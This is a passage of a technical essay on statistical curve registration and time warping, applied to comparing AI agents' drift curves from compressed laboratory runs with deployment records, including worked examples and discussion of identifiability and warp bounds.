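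The square root is there because of what a warp does to slopes. By the chain rule, the slope of x(h(t)) is x′(h(t))·h′(t), so warping a curve changes its transform from q(t) to q(h(t))√h′(t). If we warp two curves by the same h, the squared distance between them becomes

∫ [q₁(h(t)) − q₂(h(t))]² h′(t) dt = ∫ [q₁(s) − q₂(s)]² ds.

The two sides are equal by the substitution s = h(t), since ds = h′(t) dt accounts for the single factor of h′. Warping both curves by the same h therefore leaves the distance unchanged. The original curves would give no factor of h′ and plain slopes would give two, so in either case the distance would depend on the warp.

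This removes the asymmetry. If a warp h brings the laboratory curve as close as possible to the deployment curve, applying the inverse of h to both curves leaves the distance between them unchanged. The laboratory curve returns to its original form, and the deployment curve is warped instead. The smallest distance is therefore the same in both directions, and the best warp in one direction is the inverse of the best warp in the other.

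Pinching no longer helps either. The integral of q² is ∫|x′(t)| dt, the total distance that a curve travels up and down, which no warp can change. Squeezing part of a peak into a spike makes it narrower but also steeper, so its contribution to the integral stays the same. In the example of the two agents, the laboratory curve travels 1.2 in total (up 0.6 and down 0.6) and the deployment curve travels 0.8. Under the correct warp, the distance between them is √1.2 − √0.8 ≈ 0.20. Under the pinched warp, the curves agree everywhere except at the spike, which travels 0.4, so the distance is √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

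Srivastava and colleagues prove that if one curve is a multiple of the other, no warp does better than leaving them alone. Let the curves be x and a·x, with a positive, and let V be the total travel of x. After warping x by h, the squared distance is

(1 + a)V − 2√a ∫ q(t) q(h(t)) √h′(t) dt.

The integral can't exceed V, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it equals V when h(t) = t. Adding a constant to either curve makes no difference because it doesn't change the slopes.

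One simulation used 21 curves with two peaks each, whose heights varied but whose peaks already lined up. The estimated warps were very close to no warp. In another test, exponential warps of different strengths bent the time axes of such curves, and the method moved the peaks back to the right places. The method finds the best warp by filling in a table much like the one for dynamic time warping.

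The method compares slopes, so by convention it treats parallel lines as zero distance apart, even without a warp. An analyst who cares about a constant gap has to check for it separately. Slopes are also much noisier than the scores themselves. Over its last month, deployment A rises by 0.02, but with 100 invoices per check the standard error of that rise is 0.07, so the measured slope would have the wrong sign about two times in five.

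A fall in one curve, such as deployment C's after day 90, remains visible after registration if the other curve only rises. If the warp may have flat stretches, the best one reaches the end of the laboratory history by day 90 and stays there. The remaining distance between the curves is 0.40, nearly all of it from the fall. This warp is hard to believe because it implies that the agent completed 60 sessions' worth of drift in three months and none in the next three.

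### Matching the share of change

Chakraborty and Panaretos (2017), in *Functional Registration and Local Variations*, use the total travel of a curve as a clock. For each curve, they calculate the share of its total change that it has completed by each time. For a deployment of T days, this is

F_y(t) = ∫₀ᵗ |y′(u)| du / ∫₀ᵀ |y′(u)| du,

and F_x(s) is the corresponding share for the laboratory curve. With just two curves, the estimated warp matches each day to the session at which the laboratory had completed the same share:

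h(t) = F_x⁻¹(F_y(t)).

The formula has no setting that controls how far the warp may bend. Multiplying all the deployment scores by a constant doesn't change the result, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator.

For deployment A, the share by day t is (1 − e^(−t/60))/(1 − e^(−3)). The laboratory's share by session s is (1 − e^(−s/20))/(1 − e^(−3)). The two are equal when s = t/3, which is the correct warp. The table shows this match and the result of applying the method on day 90, when only half of the record exists.

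| Deployment day | Share of change, full record | Matched session | Share of change, record to day 90 | Matched session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41% | 10 | 51% | 13 |
| 60 | 67% | 20 | 81% | 30 |
| 90 | 82% | 30 | 100% | 60 |
| 180 | 100% | 60 | – | – |

The agent has completed all the change recorded so far by day 90, so the method pairs that day with the end of the laboratory run. It also pairs day 60 with session 30 instead of session 20. After this warp, every deployment score is about 18% below the matching laboratory score. An analyst would conclude that the agent drifts faster than it really does and towards a lower ceiling, although the two processes are identical.

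The square-root velocity method makes the same assumption. *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data* (2025) gives the usual condition that, once both records are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a warp must map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. For two curves that only rise, the two methods give the same warp, because the square-root velocity distance is smallest when one curve is a multiple of the other. Both methods therefore match deployment B to the laboratory curve exactly, pairing day 90 with session 13. They would match any two rising curves exactly if the curves had the same start and end values.

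The methods differ when a curve changes direction, because falls add to the share of change just as rises do. Deployment C's curve moves 0.60 in total and completes 75% of that by day 90, while the laboratory curve reaches 75% at session 25. The share-of-change warp therefore pairs C's three months of decline with the laboratory's final rise from session 25 to session 60. The curves end 0.27 apart, so the mismatch is easy to see.

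When Chakraborty and Panaretos have only separate measurements, they add up the absolute differences between neighbouring points instead of integrating the slope. This works well for exact scores but badly for noisy ones, because noise adds to the total. If an agent has levelled off at 0.55, two successive checks of 100 invoices differ by about 0.056 on average through chance. Three months of weekly checks would add about 0.73 of apparent change, more than the whole real rise in deployment A, so the clock would keep advancing after the agent had stopped drifting.

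For noisy records, Chakraborty and Panaretos therefore estimate a smooth slope first. This smoother has to be tuned, although the warp still does not, and the estimates improve more slowly as data accumulate. Their simulations used 50 curves of 101 points each without noise, and 250 curves with noise.

Chakraborty and Panaretos compared their method with three others, including the square-root velocity method. Without noise, theirs came closest to the true average curve and the main pattern of variation around it. With noise, the square-root velocity method did about as well, while the other two failed to line up the curves properly. These tests favoured the new method, since every true curve was a multiple of one common shape, the condition under which they prove that the warps are identifiable. When they mixed two shapes, the typical error in the recovered curves was at most 12.9% across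 the settings they tried, but with three it reached 29.8%.

### Two curves instead of many

Most of these methods were developed around data sets with many curves, such as the growth records of 54 girls that Marron and colleagues analyse. With many curves, it is possible to estimate a common clock. Srivastava and colleagues align all the curves to a typical one, average the results, and repeat until the average stops changing. They then set the clock so that the individual warps average to no warp. Chakraborty and Panaretos average the times at which the curves reach each fraction of their total change. With either method, a girl's growth can be early or late relative to the group.

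With one laboratory curve and one deployment curve, an analyst can estimate only how the two clocks relate, which is enough to calculate a compression factor. The bigger problem is that the analyst can't tell from a single pair how much height and timing normally vary. If the deployment's warp bends sharply, the analyst doesn't know whether aligning two runs of the same process in the same laboratory would require an equally sharp bend.

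Climate scientists often have to register just two records. *Feature Sensitive and Automated Curve Registration* (Bhaumik, Srivastava and Sengupta, 2015) registers carbon dioxide measurements from two Antarctic ice cores that cover about 400,000 years. Peaks in one core come earlier than in the other at the beginning and end but later in the middle, so a fixed stretch can't align them. The method compares every measurement in one core with every one in the other. A pair counts heavily if the warp brings its dates close together, and it raises the warp's score if its values are also close. The best warp has the highest average score. Because the method doesn't smooth the records first, it keeps the sharp peaks, which are the most useful features for dating.

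Bhaumik and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true warp as the number of measurements in the two records grows. The proof assumes that both records follow the same underlying curve apart from timing and noise. This assumption is reasonable for two ice cores, which trapped air from the same atmosphere, but an analyst comparing a compressed run with a deployment is trying to find out whether it holds.

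The method also needs more data than agent records usually contain. The simulations used 250 measurements per record. Bhaumik and colleagues warn that the result is likely to change if the two records are swapped, and that the score may hardly respond to changes in the warp if the data have no sharp changes. The method would be poorly suited to a slow decline in an agent's memory measured monthly.

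Laboratories can repeat the compressed run, which partly makes up for the limits of a single pair of curves. With 18 runs, as in most of the AgingBench experiments, an analyst could first register the runs to one another. Fixed endpoints are harmless in this step because all the runs cover the same sessions. The average of the aligned runs would be a better template than any single run, and the spread of the 18 warps would show how much timing varies when the process is the same. The analyst could then register the deployment curve to that template and check whether its warp bends more than those of the 18 runs.

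## When a warp can match any two curves

Deployment B, the straight line in the invoice example, fitted the laboratory curve better each time the warp had more freedom to bend. This was inevitable, because if two drift curves both rise throughout and share their start and end values, some warp matches them exactly, whatever processes produced them.

Let the laboratory curve x run from session 0 to session S and the deployment curve y from day 0 to day T. Both are continuous and strictly increasing, with x(0) = y(0) and x(S) = y(T). Since x never repeats a value and never skips one, each score in its range belongs to exactly one session. Write x⁻¹(v) for the session at which the laboratory score is v, and define

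h(t) = x⁻¹(y(t)).

In words, h(t) is the session at which the laboratory agent had the score that the deployed agent has on day t. Such a session always exists, because y(t) lies between the start and end values that the two curves share. On a later day the deployment score is higher, and a higher score belongs to a later session, so h increases. It is also continuous, and it runs from session 0 on day 0 to session S on day T. It is therefore a proper warp, and on every day

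x(h(t)) = x(x⁻¹(y(t))) = y(t).

This warp leaves no difference between the curves, and it is the only one that does, because only one session has the right score for each point. The same argument applies to two curves that only fall, such as two records of fading memory.

For the invoice agent, x(s) = 0.6(1 − e^(−s/20)), so x⁻¹(v) = −20 ln(1 − v/0.6). Deployment B rises in a straight line to 0.570 on day 180, which gives

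h(t) = −20 ln(1 − 0.9502t/180).

The local rate is the slope of this warp, 0.1056/(1 − 0.9502t/180).

| Deployment day | Score in both records | Matched session | Sessions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 3.4 | 0.125 |
| 60 | 0.190 | 7.6 | 0.155 |
| 90 | 0.285 | 12.9 | 0.201 |
| 120 | 0.380 | 20.1 | 0.288 |
| 150 | 0.475 | 31.4 | 0.507 |
| 180 | 0.570 | 60 | 2.12 |

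The fit is perfect, with the agent's rate rising twentyfold, from one session every nine and a half days at the start to more than two a day by the end. The last month alone covers nearly half of the laboratory run.

A perfect fit here is not evidence that the two agents drift in the same way, because any rising curve with the same endpoints would also have fitted perfectly. If the deployed agent had barely changed for five months and then jumped to 0.570 in the sixth, the warp would have been different, but the remaining error would still have been zero.

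Requiring the curves to share ends excludes very little in practice. If a deployment has only reached 0.45, a warp with a free end stops at session 28, where the laboratory score is 0.45. If the deployment ends too high, an analyst who allows for a stricter judge can multiply its scores by a constant to bring them down. If both adjustments are allowed, any rising record that starts at the right level will fit.

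Noise changes this less than one might hope. Real scores scatter, so even a steadily drifting agent will produce a few small falls. Given deployment scores y₁ to yₙ, least squares looks for sessions h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ … ≤ hₙ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − x(hᵢ))².

Because x rises, the fitted values x(hᵢ) can form any sequence that never falls and stays within the laboratory's range. The analyst is therefore fitting the best never-falling sequence to the deployment scores, which statisticians call isotonic regression. Marron and colleagues note its resemblance to the algorithm behind dynamic time warping. The shape of the laboratory curve doesn't affect how closely the sequence fits. If the scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.30, the best fit replaces the two middle ones with 0.18 and leaves a squared error of 0.0008. Any rising laboratory curve that covers the fitted values gives the same error. The error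 measures noise in the deployment record, so the analyst can't use it to judge whether the laboratory run was a good copy.

### What no warp can change

A warp changes when the deployed agent passes through each laboratory score, but it can't change the scores or their order. Since h only moves forwards, x(h(t)) rises where x rises and falls where x falls, so a peak of 0.45 remains a peak of 0.45. A warp with matched ends therefore preserves the list made up of a curve's starting value, its peaks and troughs in order, and its final value. This list is 0, 0.570 for the laboratory curve and 0, 0.45, 0.30 for deployment C, which climbs for three months and then falls for three.

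Unrestricted warping preserves only this list. If two curves without flat stretches have the same list, we can cut both at their peaks and troughs. Each pair of corresponding pieces then rises or falls throughout between the same two values, so the proof above gives a warp that matches them exactly, and these warps join into one that matches the whole curves. Comparing two curves after unrestricted warping therefore means comparing two short lists of numbers. For curves that only rise, each list has two entries, the starting and ending values.

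Mathematicians who classify functions have studied a looser version of this problem, in which heights may stretch as well as time. *Combinatorial study of morsifications of real univariate singularities* (2023) explains that curves are then distinguished only by the height ranking of their peaks and troughs, taken in order of occurrence, and by the values at the two ends. In *Algorithms and topological invariants for dynamic systems. IV* (2026), a point where a curve levels off and then continues in the same direction does not affect its class. This kind of comparison therefore cannot detect a pause in an otherwise rising drift curve, although the pause may be what interests the operator most.

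The list also determines a curve's total variation, the distance it travels up and down, so no warp can change that distance. Blake and Khasawneh (2026), in *Bridging persistence of discrete and continuous 1D maps*, write total variation as a weighted sum in which peaks count positively, troughs count negatively, and interior values count twice. For deployment C this gives 2 × 0.45 − 0 − 0.30 = 0.60. A curve that rose steadily from 0 to 0.60 would have the same total, so equal totals don't guarantee a match.

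Noise adds false peaks and troughs to the list. Blake and Khasawneh use a standard method that pairs peaks with troughs and treats small differences as more likely to be noise. If C's record had wobbled on its way up, its list might be 0, 0.24, 0.21, 0.45, 0.30. The method would pair 0.24 with 0.21, a difference of 0.03, and 0.45 with the final 0.30, a difference of 0.15. With 100 invoices per check, the standard error of such differences is between 0.06 and 0.07, so the wobble could easily be chance, while the final fall is a little over two standard errors.

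Deployment C never fits because its score falls from 0.45 on day 90 to 0.30 on day 180, while the laboratory curve only rises. Even if the warp can pause and can end at any session, the laboratory score matched to day 180 can't be lower than the one matched to day 90. If the score matched to day 90 is above 0.375, so is the one matched to day 180, and the gap on day 180 exceeds 0.075. If it is 0.375 or less, the gap on day 90 is at least 0.075. The largest gap is therefore at least 0.075, which is half the size of the fall.

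One warp reaches this limit by following C exactly until day 75, when the score is 0.375, and then staying at session 19.6 for the rest of the record. With 100 invoices per check, a gap of 0.075 is about one and a half standard errors, so an analyst could miss it. With 400 invoices, it would be about three.

The choice of measure can determine whether a comparison could ever fail. A running total of violations never falls, so an unrestricted warp will match any two such totals that start and end at the same values. A monthly rate and the revised goal-drift score can both reverse direction. But most published drift curves are flat or move mainly in one direction, so unrestricted warping would leave little to compare except their start and end values.

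### The square-root velocity distance

The square-root velocity method protects against pinching but not against the exact match. Let R_x and R_y be the total rises of two curves that only rise. Srivastava and colleagues measure distance between the transforms q, whose squares integrate to the total rise, and a warp leaves those totals alone. The squared distance after warping x is therefore

R_x + R_y − 2 ∫ q_x(h(t)) √h′(t) q_y(t) dt.

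By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is at most √(R_x R_y). It reaches that value when the slope of the warped laboratory curve is a constant multiple of the deployment's slope. For rising curves, the share-of-change warp achieves this. The smallest distance is then

|√R_x − √R_y|.

Free warping removes every difference between the curves except how much they rise. With three days per session, the distance from the laboratory curve is 0 for deployment A, which follows it exactly, and 0.30 for deployment B. After free warping, both distances are 0 because all three curves rise by 0.570.

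A fall still adds to the distance. Lahiri, Robinson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Precise Matching of PL Curves in RN* that the best match under this distance never pairs a falling stretch of one curve with a rising stretch of the other. Instead, one curve pauses while the other moves. Deployment C's distance of 0.40 from the laboratory curve comes from such a pause. Its square is (√0.570 − √0.45)² + 0.15, where 0.15 is the length of the fall. If each record has a stretch with no counterpart in the other at the same point in the history, which record pauses first may not affect the distance. Lahiri and colleagues note that there can then be infinitely many equally good matches, and the software reports one of them.

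### When a collection of curves determines the warps

Statisticians usually have many curves. Chakraborty and Panaretos prove that a large enough collection can identify the warps, which a single pair can't, under the strict condition that the aligned curves differ only by a multiplier.

In their model, every individual follows the same shape φ, multiplied by a number ξ of its own. Each individual also has its own warp T, which gives the clock time T(u) at which it reaches the common time u. The observed curve is therefore

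ξφ(T⁻¹(t)).

The shape must be smooth and have no flat stretches. The warps must be smooth and increasing, and the average of T(u) must be u. If two models that meet these conditions predict the same distribution of observed curves, their warps have the same distribution, so the warps are identifiable. Their shapes and multipliers also agree, except that both may change sign.

The proof uses the share-of-change clock from their estimation method, because multipliers don't affect it. If the common shape has completed a share p by common time u, an individual completes the same share at clock time T(u). Averaging these clock times over all individuals gives u, because the warps average to no warp. The average therefore recovers the common clock, and comparing an individual's clock times with it recovers that individual's warp.

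Under this condition, all agents drift along the same curve, each at its own pace and on its own scale. This rules out an agent whose drift has no ceiling when the others' drift has one. An analyst who relies on the theorem to compare a laboratory run with a deployment therefore assumes that both follow the same curve, which is what the comparison was supposed to test.

Chakraborty and Panaretos suggest checking whether the curves vary in only one way after alignment, as they should if the condition holds. They tried this on the growth records of 159 beetle larvae. Before alignment, the three largest patterns of variation accounted for 78.4%, 12% and 3.85% of the total. Afterwards, a single pattern accounted for 99.72%.

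The 99.72% is weak evidence that the larvae share a growth process, because larvae mostly gain weight and the method automatically produces such a result for curves that only rise. After alignment by share of change, every rising curve equals its starting value plus its total rise times one common shape, so the curves can differ only in starting value and total rise. The same check would be equally weak for a fleet of agents whose violation rates all rise.

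### How the condition fails

Chakraborty and Panaretos also show that their condition is hard to relax. Their counterexamples allow two components, fixed shapes that each individual combines in its own proportions.

In one example, adapted here to agents, every agent in a fleet drifts in a straight line on its own clock. Half of the clocks follow the warp (3t + t²)/4 and half follow (5t − t²)/4, with the length of the record set to 1. These average to t, as the theorem requires. Halfway through the record, agents with the first clock have completed 56% of their drift and agents with the second 44%. In a second fleet, all the agents share one clock, but half follow a curve that rises quickly at first and half follow one that rises slowly at first. If the curves have the right formulas, the second fleet produces exactly the same records as the first, so an operator could not tell which kind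 of fleet they have from any amount of data.

Penalties on bending don't remove the ambiguity. In another counterexample, every record is a straight line. The agents may drift in straight lines on an even clock, or their drift may contain a wave that each agent's clock cancels exactly by speeding up and slowing down. Waves of different frequencies give infinitely many explanations that fit perfectly. The usual penalties, on the warp's distance from no warp and on its curvature, can be arbitrarily small for these explanations. A penalty will still select one, generally the one with the least warping, but it fits the data no better than the others.

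However, a gentler warp can hide only a smaller wave. In the lowest-frequency version of this example, clocks whose local rate varies by up to 10% can cancel a wave of at most about 3% of the total rise. If the rate can drop almost to zero and climb to almost double, the wave can be ten times as large. An analyst who limits how much the warp can bend therefore still can't tell which explanation is true, but the limit bounds the possible error.

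Knowing the form of the curves doesn't help either. Chakraborty and Panaretos construct similar examples in which all the curves are polynomials or cubic splines.

Known landmarks do not make the warps identifiable either. In their last counterexample, every true curve is a multiple of t(1 − t), which peaks exactly halfway, but warping has shifted the peaks in the observed records. An analyst who knows where the peak belongs can realign the records using warps that are straight lines on either side of it. The aligned curves then peak at the right moment, but the shape of their flanks varies between individuals. Combined with the straight-line warps, these curves reproduce the observations exactly, as do the true curves with the true warps. The landmark fixes only one point of the warp. On each side of that point the curves only rise or only fall, so the warp can give the flanks almost any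 shape.

*Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data* (2021) credits Wagner and Kneip with the same conclusion about multipliers and observes that one can almost always attribute structured differences between curves to timing, height or a mixture of the two. Small departures from the condition cause only limited error. Chakraborty and Panaretos bound the error in the estimated warps in terms of the size of the second component relative to the first, and find that a strong trend common to all the curves reduces the error.

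Knowledge of the process sometimes makes the condition plausible for part of a record. *Exploring Covid-19 Spatiotemporal Dynamics* (2024) treats one component of height variation as reasonable for the pandemic's first wave, when each region's curve had a single peak, but not after the second wave started. Similarly, a drift record might meet the condition only until the model is replaced.

### The clock that the curves share

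Requiring the warps to average to no warp is mostly a convention. *Spatially Penalised Registration of Multivariate Functional Data* (2022) explains that registration needs a convention because we can warp the common template and adjust all the individual warps to compensate without changing the fit. Many templates therefore fit equally well, and the usual choice is the one that individuals are, on average, neither ahead of nor behind.

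Measuring each warp against the group's average clock suits children's growth, because the average child is a sensible standard. For a compressed run, it leaves out the most important quantity, which is the change in timing that all the agents share. Suppose three deployed agents reach half of their eventual drift on days 40, 60 and 80. The common clock puts that point at day 60, so one agent is a third early, one is on time and one is a third late. If everything had taken twice as long, the days would be 80, 120 and 160, and the common clock would put it at day 120. The individual warps would be the same as before, so they can't be used to detect the shared slowdown.

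A compression factor is a change of this kind because it affects every agent in the laboratory. Chakraborty and Panaretos show that if an analyst assumes the warps average to no warp, but they actually average to some other function f₀, the analyst will get a consistent answer on the wrong time scale. If f₀ is known, the analyst can convert that answer to the right time scale. Chakraborty and Panaretos say that what matters is "that the objective time scale be known".

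Collecting more runs won't determine how the laboratory's clock maps to the deployment's. A thousand laboratory runs and a thousand deployments would give an accurate average curve for each, but each curve would be on its own clock, and the analyst would still have to match one to the other. If both curves only rise, and do so between the same values, a warp can match them exactly, and it would fit equally well if the deployments followed a different process. Evidence about the clock has to come from outside the two sets of curves, for instance from logs of the agents' workload, if the analyst has reason to think that drift depends on workload.

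### Should the timing match too?

One objection is that an analyst shouldn't remove timing differences at all, because timing is part of what a compressed run is supposed to reproduce. Removing them could affect the forecast for Deployment B, whose violation rate will stay at about 0.6 if the exact match is right but will be 0.86 by day 270 if its linear trend continues.

More data would distinguish the two explanations soon after the record ends. The laboratory curve approaches 0.6 without reaching it, so the warp that matches it to B needs more and more sessions per day, and the number becomes infinite at about day 189. If the agent's rate keeps rising after that, no warp can match it. By day 240 the line would be 0.16 above the ceiling, which is more than three standard errors with 100 invoices. But by then, an operator who wanted the laboratory run to give early warning would have waited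 through eight months of real drift.

Statisticians' definitions can obscure this. In *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes*, Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues (2026) define two curves as having the same amplitude, or shape, if a warp turns one into the other. They list straight lines and steps among the features that survive warping. But by their formal definition, a straight line and a steep but smooth rise have the same shape if they share their end values. Deployment B and the laboratory curve also have the same shape by this definition.

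Warps can also contain information worth keeping. When Marron and colleagues aligned the peaks in their wine spectra, the sizes of the shifts clearly separated the red wines from the whites and rosés. Keeping only the aligned spectra would have discarded that difference. They add that the timing of bursts in nerve cell recordings may matter more than their height. *Functional Data Analysis* (2023), a survey of the field, says that most methods focus on alignment for cases where timing is not of interest, although some recent ones analyse timing and height together.

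The main reply to the objection is that some questions are only about the order of events. Chabassier and colleagues studied patients who started a GLP-1 drug, which is used for weight loss. In their simulations, every patient loses weight sharply and then regains some of it, but at different times. Averaging the patients day by day produces a long, shallow plateau that suggests a lasting effect. Aligning them before averaging shows the rebound. In real weight records, alignment also revealed a rebound that the ordinary average had hidden. A doctor who wants to know whether weight tends to come back needs the order of events more than the dates. An engineer might ask whether an agent's violation rate ever recovers after a compaction, however long that takes.

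Whether timing counts as a mismatch therefore depends on how the operator will use the result. Suppose the operator plans to reset the agent's memory when its violation rate reaches 0.3. At three days per session, the laboratory run reaches that rate on day 42, while deployment B reaches it on day 95. A warp that removes this difference also removes the information the operator needs to schedule the reset.

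The reply also works only if the records contain events that could have happened in a different order. Any two curves that rise from 0 to 0.570 pass through the same scores in the same order, so a comparison that ignores timing will always match them. Peaks and troughs make a mismatch possible, and so does a second measure. Suppose the laboratory agent forgets half of its facts before its violation rate reaches 0.1, while the deployed agent reaches 0.1 with its memory intact. Because the same warp has to apply to both measures, it can't make the forgetting come first in both records.

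## Limiting how far a warp may bend

A warp with no limits can make deployment B, the straight line in the invoice example, match the laboratory curve exactly. A good fit is therefore evidence only if the warp could not have bent enough to produce such a match. Analysts can limit how often the local rate changes, set a maximum and minimum rate, penalise distance from a reference warp, or penalise changes in rate.

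### Knots, bounds and penalties

The simplest restriction is to build the warp from a few straight pieces that meet at knots, the points where the rate may change. With no knots, a warp that starts at session 0 on day 0 is the fixed stretch t/c. Each knot adds two unknowns, its date and the new rate, so six monthly checks are hardly enough to estimate even one knot.

Limiting the number of knots restricts how often the rate can change, but not by how much. For deployment B, a single knot at day 120 and session 20 reduces the largest gap from 0.19 to less than 0.05.

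Bounds on the local rate limit the size of the change instead. The analyst chooses a lowest and a highest rate and allows only warps whose slope stays between them, much as Sakoe and Chiba limited the slope of a path. An upper bound also prevents pinching, because pinching requires a warp to pass through part of the laboratory history almost instantly. The bounds are in sessions per day, so an operator can compare them with records of the agent's work.

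A penalty discourages bending without forbidding it. Deriso and Boyd (2019), in *A General Optimization Framework for Dynamic Time Warping*, rescale both records to run from time 0 to time 1. With squared penalties, they choose the warp that minimises

∫₀¹ [x(h(t)) − y(t)]² dt + λ₁ ∫₀¹ [h(t) − t]² dt + λ₂ ∫₀¹ [h′(t) − 1]² dt,

where h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The first integral is the mismatch that remains after warping. The second measures how far the warp runs ahead of or behind the line h(t) = t, which means no warping. The third measures how far the local rate departs from 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each kind of warping costs.

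Other penalties fit the same framework. An infinite penalty outside a chosen range sets hard bounds on the rate. If the penalty uses absolute values instead of squares, the best warp tends to keep exactly to the reference rate for long stretches and depart only in a few places. That would suit an agent whose clock ran evenly except during one busy fortnight.

However, the line h(t) = t is a poor reference for drift records because, like the diagonal that a window follows, it implies a compression factor that depends only on the lengths of the two records. If deployment A, whose true factor is 3, has reached day 90, a heavy penalty would pull the estimate towards 90/60 = 1.5.

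A better reference is t/c, with c estimated at the same time as the warp and the laboratory end left free. In days and sessions, the quantity to minimise becomes

∫₀ᵀ [x(h(t)) − y(t)]² dt + λ₁ ∫₀ᵀ [h(t) − t/c]² dt + λ₂ ∫₀ᵀ [h′(t) − 1/c]² dt.

If λ₁ is zero, the best value of 1/c for any given warp is its average rate, h(T)/T, because the mean minimises the sum of squared deviations. The penalty then depends only on how much the rate varies, and it is zero for any warp with a constant rate. However, the squared differences are smaller when rates are low, so the penalty biases the estimate towards warps that cover too few sessions. Using [ln(c·h′(t))]² in the last integral corrects this and penalises doubling the rate as much as halving it.

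A penalty on changes of rate needs no reference warp. The usual form is ∫ [h″(t)/h′(t)]² dt, which is zero for any warp h with a constant rate. Wu (2026), in *Sobolev-Regularized Objective Functions for Robust Pairwise Alignment of Functional Data*, compares several penalties and lists a weakness of each. Penalising distance from the no-warp line also penalises large but genuine timing differences. Penalising the second derivative h″ alone doesn't stop a warp from running backwards. Penalising h″/h′ allows sharp corners in the curve of local rates.

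Penalising only the curvature of the log of the rate leaves some bends unpenalised. This is a serious gap for drift data, because the exponential bend fits deployment B to within about 0.03, yet it receives no penalty because its log rate is a straight line. Wu's penalty adds the squared slope of the log rate to its squared curvature. Wu proves that keeping this sum small also keeps the rate within a limited range.

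The weights are harder to choose than a bound because they have no obvious scale. *Elastic Shape Analysis of Movement Data* (2024) describes trying a range of weights and inspecting the results. With no penalty, the warps had sharp corners like a staircase and forced curves with different underlying structures into alignment. With a weight of 4, the warps barely changed the timing and left the curves poorly aligned. The researchers could look for these signs because they had many curves, including atypical ones.

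An analyst with one pair of curves can derive a weight from two measurable quantities: the standard error σ of each score and the typical month-to-month variation τ in the log of the rate. If both kinds of variation are roughly normal and independent, the appropriate weight on the sum of squared log rates is σ²/τ². With σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.2 (about 20% variation in the monthly rate), the weight is 0.0625. Over six monthly checks, the exact warp for deployment B would remove 0.11 of squared error but add a penalty of 0.22, so the method would reject it. It would still choose a gentler bend that removes part of the gap.

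### How much freedom deployment B needs

Deployment B and the laboratory run have the same start and end values, so a warp that matches both ends covers 60 sessions in 180 days, an average of one session every three days. If the rate may vary twofold either way, it can range from one session every six days to two every three days. The exact warp for B starts below this range, ends well above it, and stays within it only from about day 69 to day 159.

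A permitted warp can still come close. At the lowest rate, the warp must have reached at least session t/6 by day t. To arrive at session 60 on day 180 without exceeding the highest rate, it must also satisfy

h(t) ≥ 60 − (2/3)(180 − t).

The exact warp lies below or almost on these limits throughout the record, so the best permitted warp follows the limits. It runs at the lowest rate until day 120 and session 20, then at the highest rate to the end. The largest remaining gap is 0.046, around day 55. With 100 invoices in each record, that is less than one standard error. Even a twofold bound lets the warp hide most of the original gap of 0.19.

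The table repeats the calculation for other bounds. Its last column shows how many invoices each check in each record would need for the largest gap to equal three standard errors.

| Rate may vary by a factor of | Permitted sessions per day | Largest gap | Invoices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no variation) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 0.27 to 0.42 | 0.14 | 180 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 330 |
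| 2 | 0.17 to 0.67 | 0.046 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.014 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 0.08 to 1.33 | 0.004 | 230,000 |
| 6.4 | 0.05 to 2.13 | 0 | – |

B fits perfectly once the rate may vary 6.4-fold from its average, because the exact warp ends at 2.12 sessions per day, which is 6.4 times the average. At limits well below this, the gap is already too small for any realistic amount of testing to detect. B would fit even more easily with the end free and c estimated, since the best-fitting fixed stretch would then leave a largest gap of only 0.09.

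A fit reported over a range of bounds is more informative than a single fit. For deployment A, which follows the laboratory curve exactly, the gap would be zero in every row. For deployment C, which rises and then falls, it would be 0.27 in every row, because matching the ends pairs scores of 0.30 and 0.570. Only B's result depends on the bound, and the table shows how uneven the clock must have been for the two processes to be the same. The operator can then look for evidence that the clock was that uneven.

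### Setting the bound from logs

As with window widths, the loosest bound would always give the best fit, so it's better to set the bound before looking at the drift scores. Geologists who align ocean sediment cores have outside evidence for such a bound, because radiocarbon dates from other cores show how much sedimentation rates normally vary.

For an agent, the evidence could be the number of sessions, tokens or memory writes per day. Suppose the invoice agent handled between 800 and 1,500 invoices a month, with an average of 1,100. Its monthly workload ranged from 0.73 to 1.36 times the average, so a bound of 1.5 covers it with a small margin. Under that bound, B still has a gap of 0.10, which checks of about 330 invoices each would detect.

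The analyst should average the logs over the interval between checks. If an agent is idle at weekends, its daily rate keeps dropping to zero, but its monthly rate may hardly change, and monthly checks can't show such short pauses. A bound based on daily counts would let the warp speed up or slow down for months at a time.

Different logs may give different bounds. An agent that begins to read long contracts may use three times as many tokens without running any more sessions. If nobody knows which count matters for drift, the analyst can compute a bound from each and report the fit under every bound. If B fits only under the token-based bound, the claim that the two processes match depends on the assumption that token use drives drift.

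An operator who already knows what drives drift can use the running total of that quantity as the warp. For example, if drift depends on the number of invoices handled, and N(t) is that number by day t, then h(t) = N(t)/b, where b is the number of invoices that correspond to one laboratory session. The only unknown is b, and the warp can bend only where the rate of invoices changed. An operator who is less sure can use N(t)/b in place of t/c as the reference for a penalty.

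A bound from logs can also be too tight, because drift may depend on something the logs don't record, such as how unusual the invoices were. The clock might then have varied more than the bound allows, and a timing difference would look like a height difference. This is another reason to show several bounds and mark which one came from the logs.

### Holding out some of the checks

To guard against overfitting, Deriso and Boyd randomly divide the time points into two halves, fit the warp to one half and measure the mismatch on the other. They repeat this over a grid of values for λ₁ and λ₂ to find the weights with the smallest error on the held-out points.

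This test catches a warp that bends to fit noise. But Deriso and Boyd demonstrate it on a target record that they made by warping the original signal with a known function. The two records differed only in timing, so the example can't show what happens when the processes themselves differ.

Deployment B shows the problem. Suppose an analyst fits a warp to days 0, 60, 120 and 180 and joins the matched sessions with straight lines. The table compares the warp's predictions for the three held-out days with those of the fixed stretch at three days per session.

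| Held-out day | Deployment B | Fixed stretch | Warp fitted to the other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.236 | 0.104 |
| 90 | 0.285 | 0.466 | 0.300 |
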